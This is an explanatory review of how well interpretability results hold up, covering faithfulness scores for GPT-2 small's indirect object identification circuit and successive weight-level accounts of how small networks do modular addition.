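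Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was about 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, even though it has half as many heads. But it did clearly worse on completeness tests that used random subsets or whole types of head, so a researcher who tested only faithfulness would have chosen the less complete explanation. Under the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

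The paper also acknowledges that it does not explain the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns or how these heads use the induction heads' output. For lack of time, it omits some checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads. The MLPs may be the largest omission. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name got the higher logit.

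Lin and Liu fault five studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, for basing a causal claim on a validation score. In this case the criticism seems harsh, because the greedy search does test whether the circuit includes every pathway the model uses, and Wang and colleagues published the result even though it was unfavourable.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

The 87% is the result of one experiment. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that any such test requires, besides the choice of output measure. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all the same choices.

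The meaning of the score depends most on what replaces the removed parts. Setting a head's output to zero (zero ablation) removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with an average, or with its value from one other sentence (a "resampled" value), removes only what varies between the sentences. So a circuit tested with zeros must compute that a name comes next, while one tested with averages is given that information. In a tiny transformer compiled from a program, Miller and colleagues found a connection that carries only the positions of the words. Zero ablation includes it in the circuit because the computation needs it, but resampling leaves it out because positions are the same in every input. Both results are valid because the two tests require the circuit to perform different tasks.

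Researchers also choose whether to remove nodes or edges. Removing a node, such as an attention head, removes its effect on everything downstream. Removing an edge cuts the connection between two components and leaves their other connections intact. Researchers can remove parts at every position in the input or only at some. They can damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and they can intervene on the circuit itself or on everything outside it.

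Miller and colleagues changed some of these settings for the IOI circuit, and the score moved each time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Remove edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
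| Take the averages over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the subject's name comes first | Higher than where the indirect object comes first |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher than averaging first |

A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because it means the circuit gives the right name a bigger advantage than the full model does. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues tested those edges at those positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think such a result would have made Wang and colleagues less confident, and might have led them to a different circuit.

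Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of replacement values. One completes variable names in Python documentation, and under edge ablation it did significantly better with averages than with resampled values. The other recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With resampled values it got 0% right, compared with 33% for guessing, because those values came from an athlete in a different sport and carried a wrong answer. It scored much higher with averages. This doesn't refute the paper that proposed the sports circuit, which aimed to find where in the model the recall happens and didn't claim to have the full circuit.

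The choice of output measure can also change the behaviour that needs explaining. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3% of IOI prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) checks for the expected name as the next token and reports an accuracy of about 80%. Wang and colleagues report that the model gives the correct name an average probability of 49%.

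Faithfulness scores are still informative, but they are hard to interpret unless you know how they were computed. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form in which it was proposed, so a claim about edges should be tested on edges. Beyond that, they say, there is often no clearly correct method. In August 2026, researchers went on to test a grid of analysis choices on the IOI task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores each circuit in six ways, because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. It also compares the circuit with random ones.

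### A perfect average with every prediction wrong

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then compared the averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the invented four-prompt example below, a positive number means a preference for the right name and a negative number means a preference for the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
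|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −20% |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −67% |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | −400% |
| 4 | −3 | 3 | −100% |
| Average | 1 | 1 | −147% |

The circuit and the model have the same average logit difference, so the faithfulness gap is zero and the circuit recovers 100% of the model's logit difference. But the circuit picks the opposite name from the model on all four prompts, so it is wrong as an explanation of what the model does.

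Averaging the percentages would show that this circuit is bad, but it would miss some other bad circuits. If the model's logit difference is 2 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 4 on one and 0 on the other, the percentages are 200% and 0%, which also average 100%. Percentages also become unstable when the model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. This is probably why Miller and colleagues saw a few IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

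The IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small's average performance but overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others. It could not realistically be wrong on every prompt and still match the average, because GPT-2 small is right on nearly all of them. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the circuit's per-prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and they want researchers to report the worst case too.

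One remedy is to use KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so errors on one prompt can't cancel out errors on another. It also covers every possible next word, so it would detect a circuit that prefers "Mary" to "John" by the right amount but predicts "them". *MechRL* (2026) bases its faithfulness score on KL divergence and uses the score as the reward for a program that learns to prune connections from GPT-2 small.

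Some researchers still average percentages, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuits that four models use to handle the difference between living and non-living things. It takes the smallest circuit whose faithfulness, averaged over pairs of prompts, reaches 85%. Stating the rule plainly is good practice, and it lets readers see the rule's weakness. A circuit with a faithfulness of 150% on one pair and 20% on another would pass, because the average is 85%.

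### What the negative heads were doing

A faithfulness test checks which heads belong in the circuit, but not the descriptions of what they do, because changing a description doesn't change the experiment. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, does test proposed roles. Wang and colleagues observed that the two negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name. They speculated that this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident, but a faithfulness test can't confirm that explanation.

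McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two, head 10.7, on ordinary web text like the text GPT-2 was trained on. They found that its function isn't specific to names. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model tend to predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love". Head 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for better continuations such as "war". In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary". Suppressing copies in this way usually improves the model's predictions.

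Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For about 85% of the words in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the word, that word is among the ten it suppresses most. For about 96%, the head attends most strongly to the word when the model is already predicting it.

To find out how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression. They let the head act only on the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those words' logits. Averages replaced the rest. They then measured how far this moved the model's predictions, as a KL divergence, and compared it with the effect of replacing the head's whole direct contribution with an average. The share explained is

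1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the whole contribution averaged out),

and it came to 76.9%. On the 1% of cases where the head matters most, it was 88.1%.

This is much stronger support for a head's role than the IOI study could give, because it covers a broad range of text and measures how much remains unexplained. Still, McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when the head will suppress a copy, or how strongly, and they didn't rule out the hedging idea. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so it does make the model more cautious, but they note that this could be a side effect.

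Copy suppression also accounts for some of the backup behaviour. When a researcher removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, the negative heads have less to suppress, and the logit difference partly recovers. The two negative heads account for 39% of this self-repair on IOI. The backup name movers work differently, and McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain how.

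So the IOI circuit kept these two heads and lost its account of them. Its 87% was the same before and after.

### Prompts on which the circuit should fail

If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence that mentions Mary again, such as one saying that Mary enjoyed her day, before John hands over the milk. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, which should do no harm if the explanation is right, the error rate was 0.4%. These results were a success for the explanation, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of the passages without it.

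They ran only the full model on these passages. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit, which they expected to fail, on prompts that mention Mary twice ("DoubleIO") or three times ("TripleIO").

| Prompt type | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Circuit divided by model | Same ratio after repair |
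|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.765 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.778 |

The circuit got almost every prompt right, and did so more decisively than the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. On ordinary sentences the only repeated name is the second "John", so Wang and colleagues' circuit lets the duplicate token heads receive input only from that position. Running the circuit alone means knocking out all the other paths, including the one from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore detects only that John is repeated. It suppresses John and gets the answer right because the test has removed the information that makes these prompts difficult, which is that Mary is repeated too. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between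 the two repeated names.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits the model uses on these prompts. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for DoubleIO and 20 more for TripleIO. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the heads, since finding the same ones again would be very unlikely if the original list had been wrong. It is less true of the algorithm, because "discard any name that appears twice" leaves nothing to output when both names do. The model still chooses between them somehow, and it does better when Mary comes first. One previous token head seems to be involved, since it attends mostly to whichever name came first, but Nainani and colleagues left the details to future work.

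Not every IOI circuit holds up this well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built circuits for several versions of the task with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every connection without patching them one by one. Each circuit kept 5% of GPT-2's connections, a reasonable size, but several scored near or below zero even on the version they were built for. For example, the circuit for sentences that name Mary first got −0.12 on those sentences. These circuits didn't reproduce the behaviour to begin with, so the near-zero or negative scores that many circuits got on other versions aren't good evidence that circuits fail to transfer.

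### How researchers score a match now

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives researchers a common test built on four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its circuit track scores methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of connections to all of them. It replaces the values of everything outside the circuit with those from a paired prompt that has been changed in a fixed way. The final scores come from a private test set whose IOI sentences contain new names.

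Faithfulness at each size is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty)),

where *m* is a logit difference and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0 and an exact match scores 1. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers were using faithfulness for two purposes, so they split it into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under *f* across all sizes, and it rewards a method for finding components that help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between *f* and 1, so it penalises overshooting as well as undershooting, and 0 is best. For someone who wants to know whether an explanation matches the model, CMD is the score to look at.

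The IOI task is close to solved as measured by CMD. Random circuits score 0.75 on GPT-2 small, and good methods scored about 0.03 in the original paper. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which the best entries reached 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on a small Qwen model. CPR reached 2.43 on GPT-2, which means the circuits beat the full model by a wide margin on average. Success doesn't always carry over between models. One entry had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, not far from the random score of 0.72.

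A good CMD score supports the claim that a method can find parts of this model that, for most circuit sizes, preserve its preference between two answers on new examples of the same task. Random circuits score far worse. The score doesn't show what any part does, as the negative heads illustrate, or that no other set of parts would score as well. It also doesn't show how the circuit would behave on kinds of prompts that aren't in the test set.

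Mueller and colleagues also tested whether each method finds the right connections. They trained a model to solve IOI with a known circuit, then scored how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Patching every connection individually, which had given the best CMD on GPT-2 (0.02), scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking. A refined version of EAP scored best, at 0.81. Because the two models are different, the comparison doesn't prove that the GPT-2 circuits are wrong. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for individual patching because it is so slow. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low CMD as proof that a method has recovered the mechanism.

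CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand. Suppose a method's circuits reproduce none of the behaviour until they contain 2% of the connections, then match the full model perfectly from that size on. Its CMD would be about 0.02, as good as the best entries on GPT-2. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) make this objection and propose a summary score that measures size on a logarithmic scale, so that a method gains most by capturing the behaviour with small circuits.

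Two further tests measure what happens when the circuit is removed. "Kill" is the performance lost when a researcher patches the circuit, as a share of what is lost when every candidate component is patched. It can detect a problem that faithfulness misses, since a circuit may do a task on its own even though the intact model could do it equally well without that circuit. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the model's performance on IOI and an average of 15% on the other tasks, its net score is 0.75.

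Vaidyanathan and colleagues show why scoring heads one at a time is a poor way to build a circuit. On IOI, the backup name movers got an importance score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensate when a name mover is removed. When the researchers prevented this by holding components further downstream at their original values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Their method, JuntaLearner, therefore scores heads in groups. It beat the faster approximate methods on the kill and net measures across five tasks and three models, and did at least as well as exact patching of single heads. The same team designed the method and the measures, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

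The net score may also conflict with completeness. The IOI circuit includes induction heads, and induction is one of the five tasks. Removing a complete IOI circuit will therefore probably damage induction, and the circuit will lose points for including heads that the model uses for IOI.

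## Reading the mechanism from the weights

A faithfulness score doesn't show how a circuit's parts compute their outputs, but the weights might. A language model has too many weights to read, so researchers testing how much can be learned from weights often use small networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm in such networks. Other groups have been revising the account ever since.

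### Adding numbers by adding angles

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *P*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues used *P* = 113, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. They used 30% of these to train a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The network memorised its training sums early but took around 10,000 passes through the training data to learn to do the rest. Researchers call this delayed jump in performance grokking, and Nanda and colleagues examined the network's internals to explain it.

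The algorithm they propose turns numbers into angles. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Sums with the same remainder after division by *P* land on the same point, because adding *P* to a number adds *k* full turns to its angle. The algorithm has four steps.

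1. Look up cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) in the embedding, the table of weights that turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. Score each candidate answer *c* with
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*),
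   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and output the candidate with the highest total.

Only step 2 has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. In step 3, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are the same for every sum, so fixed weights can supply them.

For example, let *P* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, so the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. With *k* = 1, the coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the other identity gives a sine of 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2, found without computing 9 or subtracting 7. In step 3, candidate 3, at (−0.90, 0.43), scores (−0.22)(−0.90) + (0.97)(0.43) = 0.62. The table gives every candidate's score at this frequency and at a second one.

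| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the right answer then leads the runners-up by only 0.38. With two frequencies, it leads by 1.60. The second frequency matters more when *P* is large. At *P* = 113, frequency 14 alone gives an answer that is off by 8 a score of 0.998, close to the right answer's 1. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the right answer.

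### The evidence Nanda and colleagues collected

The main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues present four lines of evidence for their account: repeating patterns throughout the network, the structure of the output weights, close fits to individual neurons, and ablations.

| Kind of evidence | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Embedding | Consists almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, five of which the network uses later |
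| Weights | Combined map from the neurons to the logits | Ten waves (a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies) reproduce it with an error under 0.55% of its size |
| Weights | How strongly each head is drawn to each number | A single wave per head explains 92–99% of the variation |
| Activations | Individual neurons | For 433 of the 512, products of sines and cosines at one frequency explain over 85% of the variation |
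| Activations | The ten combinations of neurons that the output weights pick out | Each is close to cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which explains 93–98% of its variation |
| Activations | Logits | A weighted sum of the five cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) terms explains 95% of the variation |
| Ablation | Replace the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas | Loss rises by 3% and accuracy stays the same |
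| Ablation | Remove everything from the logits except the five frequencies | Loss falls by 70% |
| Ablation | Remove the ten combinations of neurons | Loss rises from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than guessing at random |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. Four more networks with different random starting points showed the same pattern, with three or four frequencies each.

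The 70% fall in loss is a mismatch, like the indirect object circuit's scores above 100%, because the network evidently does something that the algorithm leaves out. But the network already got nearly every sum right with great confidence, so its loss was already tiny and the mismatch is small.

### The step without a reading

The weights support steps 1, 3 and 4 well, but step 2 is harder because it requires multiplication. An attention head can multiply because its output is the strength of its attention times the information it copies, and both can depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two copy the same information but divide their attention in opposite ways, so their products cancel and they only make the embeddings larger.

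This seems to leave the ReLU neurons to form the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. But it is not obvious how neurons that only add up their inputs and apply ReLU could multiply two numbers. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contain the products, but they didn't show how the weights leading into the neurons produce them. The formulas they fitted to 433 neurons describe the neurons' outputs without explaining what causes them.

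The main network has about 226,000 weights, and 65,536 of them lead from the attention layer into the neurons. So Nanda and colleagues directly read roughly 70% of the weights, and the rest include weights that do much of the multiplying.

### A second algorithm in similar networks

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with *P* = 59. In Model A, they fixed the attention to always weight both numbers equally, so the model's heads couldn't multiply. Model B had ordinary attention. Both models learned the task perfectly and had embeddings arranged in circles.

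Model B appeared to use the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Model A used another algorithm, the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 5, of 2 and 4, and of 8 and 10 all lie on the line from 3 o'clock to 9 o'clock, and each of these pairs adds up to 6 on the clock. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. This requires absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one by passing on the positive and negative parts separately.

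The midpoint of two numbers that are close together lies near the edge, and that of two numbers on opposite sides lies near the centre, where all the lines meet. The pizza's score for a candidate is therefore

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the clock's score times a factor that shrinks as the numbers get further apart on the circle. On the 12-hour face, 3 and 9 add up to 0 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both midpoints are exactly at the centre and the pizza can't tell them apart. The clock has no such weakness.

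Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by cutting each model's embeddings down to a single circle. Model A's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, while Model B's didn't depend on the difference. With these reduced embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in Model A's logits, and the clock formula explained 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza adds the embeddings, so its logits should respond to both in the same way, while the clock's generally shouldn't. The similarity was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B.

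These results narrow the claim about which networks the account describes, but they don't refute the account of the original network. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of the attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, at a point that depended on their width. Some seemed to mix the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later. The 34% figure covers a wide range of attention strengths and widths, so it isn't an estimate for networks like the one Nanda and colleagues studied.

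The most striking weight evidence in the original paper was the waves in the embedding and output weights, but a pizza network has both. The two algorithms differ in the computation between the embedding and the output weights, which nobody had fully read.

### How adding neurons can multiply

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the ReLU layer was still a black box, even in this classic setting. Zhong and colleagues had established what the layer does in pizza networks by running every possible input through it. To learn how the layer does this, Yip and colleagues studied networks like Model A, with fixed attention and *P* = 59.

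They found a pattern in the weights on either side of the neurons. The weights into a neuron form a wave at one main frequency, shifted by some angle φ (its phase), and the weights out of it form a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. When the network adds *a* and *b*, the neuron's activation is ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)], leaving aside the pizza's distance factor. The neuron then adds to the score of each candidate *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* + 2φ). A single neuron is a poor guide to the answer because it favours many candidates at once. But the phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is nearly the same as computing an integral:

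∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] × cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, much as a student might estimate the area on graph paper, and the neurons' individual errors largely cancel.

Because this reading covers the weights into the neurons as well as those out of them, Yip and colleagues could calculate how wrong it might be. When they checked every input, the difference between the trained network's sum and the exact integral averaged 3% to 5% of the integral's size, depending on the frequency. They also derived upper limits on the error of 48% to 70% from the weights alone. A limit below 100% shows that the reading carries some information, but these limits are 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute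 the gap to their own incomplete understanding, because they know that errors in neighbouring parts of the curve partly cancel but have no efficient way to calculate by how much.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting points and training examples. In 100 of them, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, excluding neurons whose largest component was constant. In 78 of those 100, the doubled phase held closely at every frequency the network used. Across the 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of network-frequency combinations. So the reading describes most networks of this type, but a sizeable minority fit it less well.

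They also found that the logits of the full pizza network fit the clock formula better (an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the pizza formula (0.86), which complicates how researchers tell the two algorithms apart. The clock formula fits better because most neurons also have a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency. This wave helps most when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza algorithm does poorly. Zhong and colleagues had seen extra circles at related frequencies but concluded that these didn't significantly affect the final predictions. With the second wave, a network that can't multiply in its attention heads produces almost the same logits as one that can. The good fit between the logits and the clock formula in the original paper is therefore weak evidence about how that network multiplies.

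Yip and colleagues largely completed the account for pizza networks, but they didn't study the original network. In that network, the strength of attention changes with the input, and two heads do some of the multiplying before anything reaches the neurons.

### One description for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general procedure. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders identify it if the divisors share no factors. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers (a coset), and only 11 is in both sets.

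A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors, so a network can't use the theorem directly. McCracken and colleagues propose that it instead uses approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together when arranged around a circle at a given frequency. They prove that a first-layer neuron whose weights form single waves is active only when the answer belongs to one such group. Neurons at several frequencies together narrow the answer down to one number. McCracken and colleagues say this helps explain how ReLU neurons produce products of waves, which they say Nanda and colleagues left unexplained.

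In tests on networks with one to four layers, replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted waves preserved perfect accuracy in most settings. Deeper layers of the transformers also needed waves in the sum *a* + *b*, so the simple explanation fits those layers less well.

The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks *m* frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ every wrong answer trails the right one by more than a fraction δ of the top score, provided that

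*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and a lead of a tenth (δ = 0.1), the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and five. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and when McCracken and colleagues trained networks on much larger moduli, the number of frequencies did grow in that way.

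This agreement is probably the best evidence for their account, because the account became easier to satisfy as they worked on it. They first expected networks to use exact cosets whenever the modulus has factors. The networks also used many frequencies that don't correspond to exact cosets, so McCracken and colleagues widened the idea to include approximate ones. The wider version treats the difference between the clock and the pizza as an implementation detail, and refutes neither. That is reasonable for describing what these networks have in common, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires the detail. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how many neurons each frequency needs, and they think the field must answer this before it can claim to fully understand the task. They also don't know why a one-layer network without trainable embeddings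 learns about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, instead of a handful.

### Revisions in 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer what they call a full mechanistic interpretation of simpler two-layer networks without attention. They trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23 and found the same single frequencies and doubled phases as Yip and colleagues. They add that the neurons work as a group because the network covers all 11 possible frequencies and the phases at each frequency are evenly balanced. Each neuron's contribution to the answer is noisy, but this balance makes the noise cancel across neurons.

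Their main proof replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes the multiplication much easier to see. If a neuron adds *u* and *v* and squares the result, it gets *u*² + 2*uv* + *v*², and the middle term contains the product. When *u* and *v* are waves in *a* and *b*, that term produces a peak in the score at *a* + *b*. The other two terms produce peaks half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*. He and colleagues therefore describe the output as a flawed indicator function, since a perfect one would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. Squaring gives the pizza's score from the earlier formulas, but with the distance factor squared.

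This completes the account for an idealised network whose activation function squares its input. For ReLU, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a different kind of proof. It sets the weights by formula, giving each neuron one frequency and a separate random phase for each input, and shows that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaged over the phases, the score is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with no distance factor. So neurons that only add and apply ReLU can produce the clock's formula exactly, at least in the limit, without any multiplication in attention heads. The proof shows that this mechanism is possible but doesn't show that the original network uses it.

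He and colleagues also have a theory of how training produces these weights, in which frequencies compete inside each neuron and the one with the most favorable starting values becomes dominant. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron doesn't always lead to a single frequency. This limits the generality of the training theory but doesn't affect what the weights of a finished network do.

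Most researchers still describe the 2023 result much as Nanda and colleagues did. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) says that they "fully reverse-engineered" the algorithm, and extends their method to multiplication. That description is fair in that nobody has overturned their account of the main network, but too generous if it means that they could explain every step from the weights.

### Testing the steps in sequence

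In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) examine the original network more formally. They treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to blocks of the network. Two translators connect the program to the network. One converts the network's activations into the program's values, and the other converts the program's values back into activations. An explanation must satisfy four axioms, each with a small permitted error rate.

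| Axiom | What has to hold on nearly all inputs |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Run the program from the start up to any step, and its values match those read off the network at that point |
| 2. Component equivalence | Run one step of the program on values read off the network, and its result matches the network's next values |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Swap everything up to any step for the program, and the network's final answer stays the same |
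| 4. Component replaceability | Swap a single step for the program's version, and the final answer stays the same |

Axioms 1 and 3 test the steps in sequence, so they can detect small errors that build up across steps. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues gave evidence resembling axioms 2 and 4 but none for axioms 1 and 3.

The explanation divides the algorithm into three steps: encoding the inputs, computing the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and scoring the candidates. It passed all four axioms with an error rate of 0.000335, which is the upper end of a confidence interval. The test data contained no mismatches. This supports the explanation, since the steps work both separately and together.

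The result depends on what counts as a match in the second step, the one that multiplies. The program's values there are continuous, so they never equal the network's exactly. Palumbo and colleagues counted two sets of values as the same if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, essentially every input failed axioms 1 and 2 (an error rate of 1). They conclude that the explanation doesn't fully capture the model's behaviour, and acknowledge that defining a match by later effects limits how well these axioms can check the internal steps.

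The failure is less serious than it sounds. The test has ten values to match, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. According to the original paper's figures, the algorithm leaves about 4% of the variation in a typical value unexplained, or an error of about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. With errors of that size, the ten values would almost never all round to the right decimal. The test confirms that the middle of the explanation is an approximation, which the original paper had already made clear, and that the approximation is good enough to give the right answers.

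A second network that Palumbo and colleagues trained shows more clearly why the intermediate values matter. It decides whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies a list of ten conditions. They wrote a simple and a more detailed explanation of its 34 most important neurons. The simple explanation predicted the network's final answer better, with an error rate of 0.3% against 1.3%, so a researcher who checked only the answers would have preferred it. But it was wrong about the state of the neurons on 31% of inputs, compared with 18% for the detailed one.

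Palumbo and colleagues also sketch how the axioms would apply to the circuit for indirect object identification. They don't run a full test, because Wang and colleagues don't specify how several heads with the same function combine their outputs.

### When a partial reading is strong evidence

The number of weights read is a poor measure of coverage. The 2023 reading covered most of the main network's weights, but the weights at the two ends would have looked much the same if the network had used the pizza algorithm. A more useful check is to identify which weights carry out each step of the proposed algorithm. If a step has none, a rival mechanism could fit there. This is also why the phases that Yip and colleagues measured are such important evidence. They come from both sides of the ReLU layer and must agree for each neuron for the integral to work.

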